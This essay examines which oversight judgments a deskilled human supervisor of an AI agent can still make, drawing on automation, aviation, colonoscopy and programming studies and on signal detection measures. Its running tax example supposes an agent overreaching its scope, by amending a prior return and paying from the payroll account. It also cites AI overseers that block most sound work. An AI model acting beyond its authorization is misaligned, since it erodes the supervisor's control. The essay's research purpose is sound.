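# Which oversight judgments a deskilled human supervisor can still reliably make

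## The four judgments and the knowledge each one uses

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task. Much of this work now concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a database or a bank's payment service. The person who must approve, reject, correct or stop an agent's work is its supervisor. The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out, the Act does not specify how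 those people are to keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

The gap matters because many supervisors used to do the work they now oversee, and skills tend to fade without practice. This loss is called deskilling. A deskilled supervisor still has to approve work, and each approval combines several judgments that may fade at different rates.

Take a finance manager at a firm that sells kitchen equipment in nine US states. For years he prepared the firm's sales tax returns. He sorted taxable sales from exempt ones, applied the rates of each state, county and city, filed the returns and paid what the firm owed. Two years ago the firm handed all of this to an agent, and he has not prepared a return since. He now receives a one-page summary of each return and a button that releases the filing and the payment. When he presses the button, he answers four questions at once.

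| Question | A fault in the tax case | What the manager needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work correct? | The agent taxed delivery charges in a state that exempts them | Domain skill: the practised ability to do the work himself |
| Does it follow the rules? | The agent claimed an exemption with no certificate on file, which the firm's tax policy forbids | A written text to set beside the agent's record |
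| Is this action within scope, meaning what he authorized the agent to do, touch or spend? | While preparing this month's return, the agent also amended one from last year | His own instructions and wishes |
| Does the agent lack a fact that matters? | The firm leased a warehouse in a tenth state last week, and the ledger does not show it yet | Knowledge of the current situation |

An agent's work can easily pass one of the four judgments and fail another. A tax return can be exactly right even though the agent acted beyond its scope, which is called overreach, by drawing the payment from the payroll account. An agent can also follow every written rule and instruction and still get the tax wrong.

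Only the first question obviously requires domain skill, but the others draw on it too. A manager who has forgotten what a usual exemption claim looks like will struggle to apply a policy against "unusual" ones. He knows what he wants the agent to do, but he may not recognize that a form with a dull title registers the firm with a new tax authority. He may know about the warehouse but forget that having premises in a state can oblige a seller to collect that state's tax. How well each judgment survives deskilling depends on how much domain skill it requires, which is an empirical question.

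Large organizations can divide the questions among several people. Gaube and colleagues describe arrangements where an operator watches single outputs, a domain expert reviews borderline cases and a compliance officer has a separate role. The ordinary user of an agent has no such help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, observe that this user must pursue their own goal while also giving permissions, assessing accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and appropriate, and anticipating its possible consequences.

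### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of a person in the manager's position is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators in industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to design them out of the system. But the operators keep whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with the easy parts removed. In practice, this leaves them to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced.

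Bainbridge first discusses taking over control. An experienced operator moves a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent a long time watching may have become inexperienced again. He will also have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. This loss of skill matters because he has to take over when the plant is already misbehaving and needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than average.

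She then divides the mental side of the job into long-term knowledge and what she calls working storage. Long-term knowledge is an understanding of how the process behaves, which an operator can use to work out what to try in an unfamiliar situation. People retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often, and in Bainbridge's view they acquire it only through use and feedback. They retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Working storage is a picture of the plant's current state, made up of predictions and decisions the operator has already worked out, which are more useful than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act before building it has only minimal information to act on.

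In the tax office, the manager needs long-term knowledge to answer the first question and the working picture to answer the fourth. Both get worse when he stops doing the work himself, but the working picture recovers much faster. Half an hour was enough to rebuild it in a control room, while relearning a plant takes much longer. He can also have one without the other. For example, he may have forgotten how nine states treat delivery charges but still know about the warehouse from a meeting that morning.

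Bainbridge doubted that an unskilled person could manage even monitoring, which looks like the easier duty. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Her more serious objection is that the monitor of a complex process has to know what correct behavior looks like, which takes special training or displays. Where designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster and weighs more factors than any person could, so nobody can check them in real time. The monitor can only decide whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the firm installed the computer to improve on inadequate human judgment, the human has no clear basis for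 accepting or refusing its results.

Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment. It draws on other people's studies and on plant practice, and parts of it fit the finance manager badly. His work needs no fine timing, and a tax return can usually wait a day. Bainbridge concluded that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her point about fully specified decisions applies to the arithmetic in a return but to little of the classification, where the hard errors are likely to be. Her only caution about written rules is that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility and someone has to fill the gaps. She does not discuss scope, since a plant controller in 1983 could not take on a job that nobody had given it.

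The part about long-term knowledge carries over almost unchanged. So does the awkward conclusion that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training those people.

### Other reasons for missing a fault

Suppose the agent applies last year's rate for one county and the manager approves the return. Deskilling would explain the approval, but so would several other causes, and an outside observer couldn't tell them apart.

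*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the atrophy of a skill the learner once had. The learner keeps some knowledge of the task but loses fluency and depth. The remedy, simple in principle, is to bring back the practice that the AI displaced.

That remedy would not help the manager's successor, who joined the firm after the agent arrived and has never prepared a return. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, call this never-skilling. They distinguish it from deskilling and from mis-skilling, in which people adopt errors or bias from the AI. Someone who never learned the skill needs full training rather than a refresher. Bainbridge had already reported a concern that the automated plants of her day, which former manual operators monitored, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not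 be expected to have them. The difference also affects how to read experiments, which often use novices, who never had the domain skill, in place of deskilled people. If deskilled people keep some of their knowledge, results from novices may understate their ability.

Automation bias is a separate problem, and it takes two forms. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) calls them commission, where a machine's wrong advice displaces a person's correct independent judgment, and omission, where a person misses a problem because no alert appeared. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found this bias in experts as well as novices, and found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. So the manager could have approved the wrong county rate even when his skills were at their best, because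 the summary showed no sign of a problem. A month of preparing returns by hand would not fix that, but changing the order of work might, for instance by having him record his own estimate before he sees the agent's figure.

The supervisor may also not have been looking. Parasuraman and Manzey use "complacency" for the lapse in monitoring that occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Simple practice does not overcome it either, so the natural remedies to try are fewer approvals or more time for each. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both, so the two are harder to distinguish from each other than from deskilling.

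Gan and Gan also include the expert who has not followed the current situation. This person lacks the working picture that Bainbridge describes, and may need only a proper briefing.

A rough way to tell these causes apart is to give the manager the same sales records on a quiet morning, with the current rate tables but without the agent's figures. If he gets the county right, he still has the skill and the problem is deference or inattention. If he gets it wrong, his work history shows whether he lost the skill or never had it.

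### What the evidence has to decide

Mitchell and colleagues hold that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can take wrong actions with harmful or irreversible results. Testing before release cannot cover every sequence of actions, and reviewing finished outputs misses errors, so somebody has to follow the agent while it works. That takes domain skill, alertness and an understanding of what is going on. Yet using agents removes people's occasions to look for evidence, consider other possibilities and build knowledge, and people who face a stream of approval requests get into the habit of clicking through them. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of experienced software developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct once it passes its tests.

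They also describe how training agents on users' approvals can create a feedback loop. Hasty approvals reward output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, which leads users to approve later output even more hastily.

This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Some is self-reports from people who work with coding agents, and some comes from studies of chatbots and older automation. Gan and Gan looked at colonoscopy and aviation and concluded that unaided performance has weakened under routine automation, but that no study isolates the mechanism.

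Research on scalable oversight develops methods that help people supervise AI whose work they could not judge unaided, so it treats a weak supervisor as the normal case. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test such methods called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the AI does better than the participants, who lack some crucial skill or knowledge, but worse than experts. The participants must get reliable results from the AI without consulting the experts, who grade the results only at the end. In a simplified first trial, which used multiple-choice questions and an existing answer key in place of the experts, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

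The models in that trial are long obsolete, but newer evidence supports the hope. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that non-experts' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two AIs, but did not improve with a single AI adviser.

The two camps are partly asking different questions. Bowman and colleagues take the human's ability as given, as Gan and Gan note, and ask what help can add to it, while Mitchell and colleagues ask what happens to that ability over years of use. Both could be right, since good aids might raise every supervisor's score this year even as supervisors gradually lose the habits of reading and doubting that the aids rely on.

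They do disagree about whether better tools can make up for lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but don't think they are enough. They argue that explanations rely on the same mental capacities that using agents erodes, and can increase trust where it is not deserved. Work on scalable oversight also gives reasons for caution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in everyday use a person often faces one model defending its own answer. The finance manager is in this position when he asks his agent about a return, and it resembles the single-adviser arrangement that did not help participants in the study by Carro and colleagues.

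To settle the matter, researchers would need to test each of the four questions separately, comparing people without domain skill, both with and without help, against people who have that skill. The experiments by Bowman and by Carro address only the first question. Their participants chose among answers, one of which was right, and were not asked whether the AI was entitled to act or what it had not been told.

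### Hits, false alarms and d′

Comparisons of this kind need a measure that a supervisor cannot improve just by rejecting more. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It starts from two numbers. The hit rate is the share of real faults that the supervisor catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound work that he wrongly rejects. Together they give a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

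d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion to its position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means performance is no better than guessing.

Suppose the manager reviews 100 returns, of which 20 contain a fault. While his skills are intact, he rejects 16 of the 20 faulty returns and 8 of the 80 sound ones. His hit rate is 0.80, his false-alarm rate is 0.10, and his d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Two years later he rejects only 10 of the faulty returns and still rejects 8 sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28. He then becomes stricter and catches 16 faulty returns again, but he also rejects 26 sound ones. His hit rate is back at 0.80, but his d′ has barely changed, at about 1.3.

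Langer and colleagues would say that his sensitivity fell and that his response bias, the readiness to report an error on given evidence, then shifted. He can become stricter overnight, but that does not restore his skill. A test that scored only hits would not distinguish strictness from skill. A manager who rejected four out of every five returns at random would also have an expected hit rate of 0.80, but a d′ of zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which develops tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, also uses signal detection theory to model checking tasks.

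d′ is also not enough by itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models in the overseer's role, reports a 99 percent hit rate with a 58 percent false-alarm rate. The formula above gives a d′ of about 2.1, the same as the manager's in his prime, even though this overseer blocks more than half of all sound work. Both rates therefore have to be reported alongside d′. The study also records whether a rejection names the criterion the work violated, since a suspicious overseer can reject a faulty item by accident.

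These numbers are meaningless until someone defines what counts as a fault. Langer and colleagues face this problem with unfairness, because the experimenter must first choose a standard of fairness. For a tax return, the law sets the standard, at least in clear cases. For scope, the standard is what the manager wants, so a tester has to get him to state it before showing him what the agent did.

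## Which skills fade when a machine does the work

Bainbridge warned that operators who only watch a machine would lose both their skill at the controls and their knowledge of the process. Tests on airline pilots suggest that they keep most of their skill at the controls but lose more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position or working out why a reading looks strange.

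### Pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at a NASA research center. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year and nearly 18,000 over their careers. They had spent 73 percent of their career hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along a route the crew enters before departure and directs it to each new point. They were therefore in much the same position as a supervisor who sees the work every day but no longer does it. During the tests, each sat beside a second pilot who carried out tasks on request but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

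Casner and colleagues tested hand-flying by having 16 pilots fly with the autopilot on, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make), and by hand with only the basic instruments. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or ran off the scale of the course indicator. On arrival near the airport, the pilots missed 8 percent of speed assignments on autopilot, 23 percent by hand with the flight director and 15 percent on basic instruments. Altitude errors rose from 2 percent on autopilot to 10 percent in both hand-flown conditions, and course errors were rare. None of these differences was statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble with the hectic maneuver of breaking off a landing and climbing away, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the hand-flown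 conditions. Only two of the pilots ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but recent practice made no measurable difference on arrival or approach. Casner and colleagues concluded that these skills were mostly intact, if a little rusty.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. They had to navigate by radio beacons, an older method in which the crew must track the flight's progress and reset the equipment at each point on the route. All 16 had trained thoroughly in it, but none still practiced it. Only one got through the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error.

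The pilots still knew how to use the equipment. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, four never set the final course printed on their chart, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Four pilots read a new altitude off the chart and said it aloud but did not descend to it. Casner and colleagues attribute the serious errors to pilots failing to keep checking the chart, work out where the aircraft was and decide what to do next. The flight management computer does most of this for them, and its map display shows the aircraft's position at a glance.

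About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight in general or something else. Their minds were elsewhere 20 percent of the time when the computer navigated, compared with 5 percent when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation in errors). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer handled it. If so, watching actively would help supervisors preserve their skill. But a correlation among 16 people could also mean that easily distracted pilots make more mistakes on the day, whatever their past habits.

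Casner and colleagues also had no scores for these pilots from before they moved to automated aircraft, and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. They could only infer the decline from the pilots' past training in skills that many could no longer use reliably.

### Noticing a fault and diagnosing it

The most useful part of the experiment for designing oversight concerns instrument failures. The researchers disabled the system that normally announces such failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults. The altimeter lagged and the heading indicator pointed the wrong way, but only on the pilot's side of the cockpit, so correct readings were available elsewhere. The third fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

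| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Skewed heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| False airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults and diagnosed 37. The skewed heading indicator produced the widest gap: 15 pilots said that something was wrong, but only nine worked out what it was. The check that would have helped was to look at the other heading indicator, and six of the 16 showed no sign of doing so. With the altimeter, all five pilots who did not cross-check ended up at the wrong altitude. (More pilots diagnosed that fault than cross-checked it, probably because the researchers counted a cross-check only if the pilot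 mentioned it or visibly turned to look.)

The airspeed fault shows that a correct diagnosis may not be enough for a correct response. Fifteen pilots identified the problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Half the pilots triggered this warning no more than twice, and the other half triggered it four to 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, which is part of the remedy, but only five added thrust.

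A supervisor who can notice an error but not diagnose it may still be able to stop faulty work, even when he can no longer correct it. If the finance manager senses that a tax bill is too high, he can hold the return and pass it to someone who still prepares returns. To correct it himself, he would have to find out that the agent taxed delivery charges in a state that exempts them.

That inference needs some care, because the conditions made faults easier to notice. The pilots knew that researchers were watching them, and they met three faults in a single day. A cockpit also gives many simultaneous signs of what an aircraft is doing, whereas a one-page summary of a tax return may contain no sign of an error in the return. Casner and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate, which is needed along with the hit rate to calculate d′.

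Some of the trouble with diagnosis may come from limited training rather than deskilling. Three of the 16 pilots did not recall getting considerable practice with puzzling instrument readings in their original training. The seven who said they at least sometimes practiced such problems in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures, which would do little to prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

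### Skills left entirely unused

Even before cockpits were automated, pilots' manual skills lasted longer without practice than their memory for procedures. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, kept them away from flying for four months and then tested them again. Participants could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft with no loss large enough to matter in operation, but their memory for sequences of procedural steps had declined enough to matter. Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-eye skills need only occasional practice once a person has learned them well, while cognitive skills need it more often however good the original training was. US limits on inactivity are accordingly stricter for instrument flying than for visual flying.

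A US transportation study of pilots returning after time away distinguishes further among mental skills. Its 24 participants flew seven simulator scenarios, with half the participants in an Airbus A320 and half in a Boeing 737. Their factual knowledge of how the automated flight systems work and interact appeared more vulnerable to decline than other kinds of knowledge. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates from it appeared more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating. Pilots who had been away for one to two years seemed slightly slower at the more vulnerable skills, though time away did not account for all of the decline. These results are discouraging for oversight, because much of what a supervisor does when reading an agent's report is collecting and combining information.

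Larger reviews cover many occupations and laboratory tasks. An older meta-analysis pooled 189 data points from 53 articles and measured skill loss with d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations (not the d′ of signal detection). The loss grew from almost nothing right after training to a d of −1.4 after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a normal curve, a person who began at the average would end up below roughly 92 percent of newly trained people. Skills held up better on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and better on tasks that depend on speed than on those that depend on accuracy. Preparing a sales tax return is cognitive work in which accuracy matters more than speed, so it is in the more vulnerable group in both comparisons.

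The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, though, so nobody should use −1.4 as a forecast for a particular job. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis with 1,344 results from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews rested on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short gaps. This meta-analysis covers procedural skills with a physical component, so it may not apply directly to desk work. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) finds faults in how researchers have designed, measured and analyzed such studies, and says there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people keep.

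Most supervisors also still see the work, unlike the people in these reviews, who stopped altogether. The manager, for example, sees a return every month. Seeing the work is not always enough to keep the skill, since the 747 pilots lost theirs while watching a computer navigate on every flight. Their results cannot show how much faster they would have lost it without that exposure.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

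The best-known evidence on modern AI, as distinct from autopilots and flight computers, comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

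*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the tool switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

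*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The study found no significant change in the doctors' unaided performance.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
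| Examinations in the main analysis | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 over three periods |
| When doctors worked unaided after exposure | On AI-free days, while still using AI on other days | After AI use had ended |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, by the doctor's own estimate |
| Unaided rate before and after exposure | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |

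Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains much of the difference. The Polish doctors were alternating between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A decline that appears only during a period of AI use could disappear once that period ends. That sounds more like a change of habit than a loss of skill, and it fits the cause Budzyń and colleagues propose, that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off. The speed of the decline also suggests a change of habit. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but that experience also makes it hard to believe they forgot in three months what they had practiced for an average of 27.6 years.

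The two teams also counted different growths. In Poland, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before (0.062) as after (0.063), so they were probably missing smaller or less serious growths. The Norwegian team ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have detected a decline limited to those.

Another difference is how much the doctors relied on the tool. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it. Their rate was 28.3 percent before they used it and 26.7 percent during use. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been averse to the tool, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to an aid have little to unlearn when they stop using it. The amount of exposure alone can't explain the results, because the experienced Norwegians each performed about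 180 AI-assisted examinations, compared with about 40 per doctor in the Polish data.

The Polish decline may also have causes other than AI. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors might spend less time looking, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission and thinks differences between the patients in the two periods probably remained after adjustment. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised caution about treating AI as the only cause.

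Deskilling alone does not easily explain one figure in the Polish data. On days with AI in the second period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, below their unaided rate before the tool arrived. Since randomized trials have generally found that AI raises detection, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looks good in trials partly because exposure to it has made the unaided doctors worse. That could be right, but then using the tool made up for only about half of the decline in detection it had caused.

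The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI use were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better. Among the less experienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final period. That group had also had more than a year of extra practice, which could hide a loss.

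In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls the Polish finding an early signal, which seems about right. Detection may well drop while doctors alternate between aided and unaided work, but neither study shows that the drop lasts.

### Learning a new skill with AI help

The doctors and pilots had a skill to lose. Never-skilling can affect experienced workers too, since their tools and rules keep changing.

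Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 programmers. All of them wrote Python code at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

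The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not statistically significant. Everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second. An employer who looked only at the finished code would have no reason to suspect that the AI group understood it less.

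Shen and Tamkin divided the quiz into questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), reading code, and the concepts behind the library. The gap between the groups was largest for debugging and smallest for reading. Their explanation is that both groups saw plenty of code during the tasks, but the people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The analysis was exploratory, as the researchers had not planned it before collecting the data. Its result resembles the one from the cockpit, where people with little practice at dealing with faults also did comparatively well at following what was in front of them and worse at explaining what had gone wrong.

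Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI assistant. Four programmers who handed over all the coding averaged 39 percent, and four who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and resolved their own errors averaged 65 percent. Two who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have preferred to ask better questions.

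Overall results differed in other experiments, but the effect similarly varied with how people used the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mainly among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, and most of the gain remained a week later. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

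An agent hands over finished work by default, so its supervisor will tend to resemble the programmers who delegated everything. Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more knowledge with agents than with their chat assistant, because a person using a chat assistant at least has to think about what to ask. They did not test this, and they gave their quiz right after the tasks, so it did not measure how much either group would have known a month later.

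### Doing the work and judging it

None of these experiments tested people in the finance manager's position, deciding whether to approve an agent's finished work. The pilots had to fly, the doctors had to find growths, and the programmers had to answer questions about a library. The instrument failures and the debugging questions came closest to oversight, and people had particular trouble with both.

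People may be better at judging a task than their own poor performance suggests. They can often recognize a wrong answer that they could not have corrected. The pilots who forgot to descend had just read the correct altitude aloud. If an autopilot had been flying and they had only had to compare its altitude with the chart, they might still have known enough to do that.

But doing a task forces a person to pay attention in a way that judging it does not. The pilots' minds wandered far less when they had to navigate themselves. A test that asks a supervisor to do the work therefore measures him at his most alert. He could avoid an error on the test and still miss the same error in a summary at the end of a long day. So these tests may understate a supervisor's knowledge and overstate his attention, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

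The colonoscopy figures are also imperfect measures of judgment because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, so the adenoma detection rate is not a true hit rate. The studies do not report how often doctors removed harmless tissue by mistake, so a fall in detection could reflect a shift in response bias instead of a loss of sensitivity.

These studies mostly concern the first of the manager's four questions, whether the work is correct. The navigation errors also concern whether he knows the current situation, since the pilots lost track of where they were. A few of those errors are relevant to written rules, which help a supervisor who has forgotten them only if he remembers to look them up. Several pilots got the minimum altitude and the final course wrong, even though both were printed on a chart in the cockpit.

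### Where a novice can stand in for a lapsed expert

In experiments, novices are a good substitute for deskilled supervisors when the work involves something the supervisors never learned. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had years of experience, but the library was new to them. The finance manager is in the same position when a state introduces a new tax after he has stopped preparing returns.

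Novices are a poorer substitute for a deskilled supervisor who keeps part of what he once knew. Nearly all the lapsed navigators could tune the beacon, fly to it and notice that the heading indicator did not match the other instruments, which a person with no flight training could not have done. An experiment with novices would have missed the gap between noticing a fault and diagnosing it, because novices would probably have failed at both.

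An aid that works for novices won't necessarily work as well for people who know more. In the Norwegian results, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 percent of examinations with AI, up from 31.9 percent without it, while the experienced doctors gained nothing. If experienced people ignore or resent an aid, we can't learn much about how they will use it from a successful trial with beginners.

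Experience can also protect people from bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Results from novices alone would have overstated how easily a wrong suggestion misleads an expert, although the experts still did badly. The experts were still in practice, so the experiment does not show how much of this resistance a supervisor might lose after two years without doing the work.

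Of the differences between novices and deskilled experts, misplaced confidence is the hardest to learn about by studying novices. A novice who is unsure how a state taxes delivery charges has an obvious reason to look it up. The manager remembers how that state taxed them two years ago. That knowledge helps if the rule is the same, but he may not think to check whether it has changed or whether he remembers it correctly. The programmers who used AI rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, which suggests they had some sense of what they had missed. There is no comparable evidence for the experts because neither Casner and colleagues nor the two colonoscopy teams asked them to predict how well they would do without the machine.

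## Checking whether the work is correct, without AI help

A person who can no longer do a job may still be able to check it, provided checking is easier than doing, as it plainly is for some kinds of work. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but someone with no skill at solving sudoku can check the finished grid in a minute or two by confirming that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once and that the printed clues are unchanged. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. Factoring a number of a few hundred digits can take a large cluster of computers months, but a laptop can confirm the answer at once.

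The checker in these cases needs none of the solver's skill. A former sudoku champion who had forgotten every solving technique could check a completed grid as reliably as ever. Someone who cannot write a sorting program can test one by giving it a jumbled list and seeing whether the output is in order.

These checks are easy because the definition of success is complete, anyone can apply it, and the answer contains everything needed to do so. Checking is no longer easy if the solver reports that a sudoku has no solution, because the checker has no answer to inspect. He must either search for a solution himself or follow an argument that none exists. A sales tax return contains both kinds of claim. The finance manager can look up whether a county's rate is 1.25 percent. But the return alone can't show him whether a taxable sale is missing, so he has to go back to the sales records.

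Testing a program against known outputs is a weaker check than inspecting a completed sudoku, because it covers only the inputs somebody tried. A program that calculates tax might get 50 test invoices right and fail on the first one that includes a refund.

The main objection to the claim is that much work has no quick test. Suppose the agent has sorted 2,000 sales into taxable and exempt. To check the whole list, the manager has to do the job again. For each sale, he has to look at what the firm sold, recall how the state treats it and decide which group it belongs in, as he did when he prepared the returns himself.

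The supervisor could check a random sample instead of every sale. If 20 of the 2,000 sales are in the wrong group, a random sample of 100 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling cuts his work by 95 percent, but checking each sale still takes the same skill. It therefore helps a busy expert much more than it helps someone who has forgotten the rules.

### What different checks demand

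Whether checking is easier than doing depends on which check the supervisor uses. He can use five kinds of check on a tax return, and they differ greatly in what they require of him.

| Check | Example from the tax return | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
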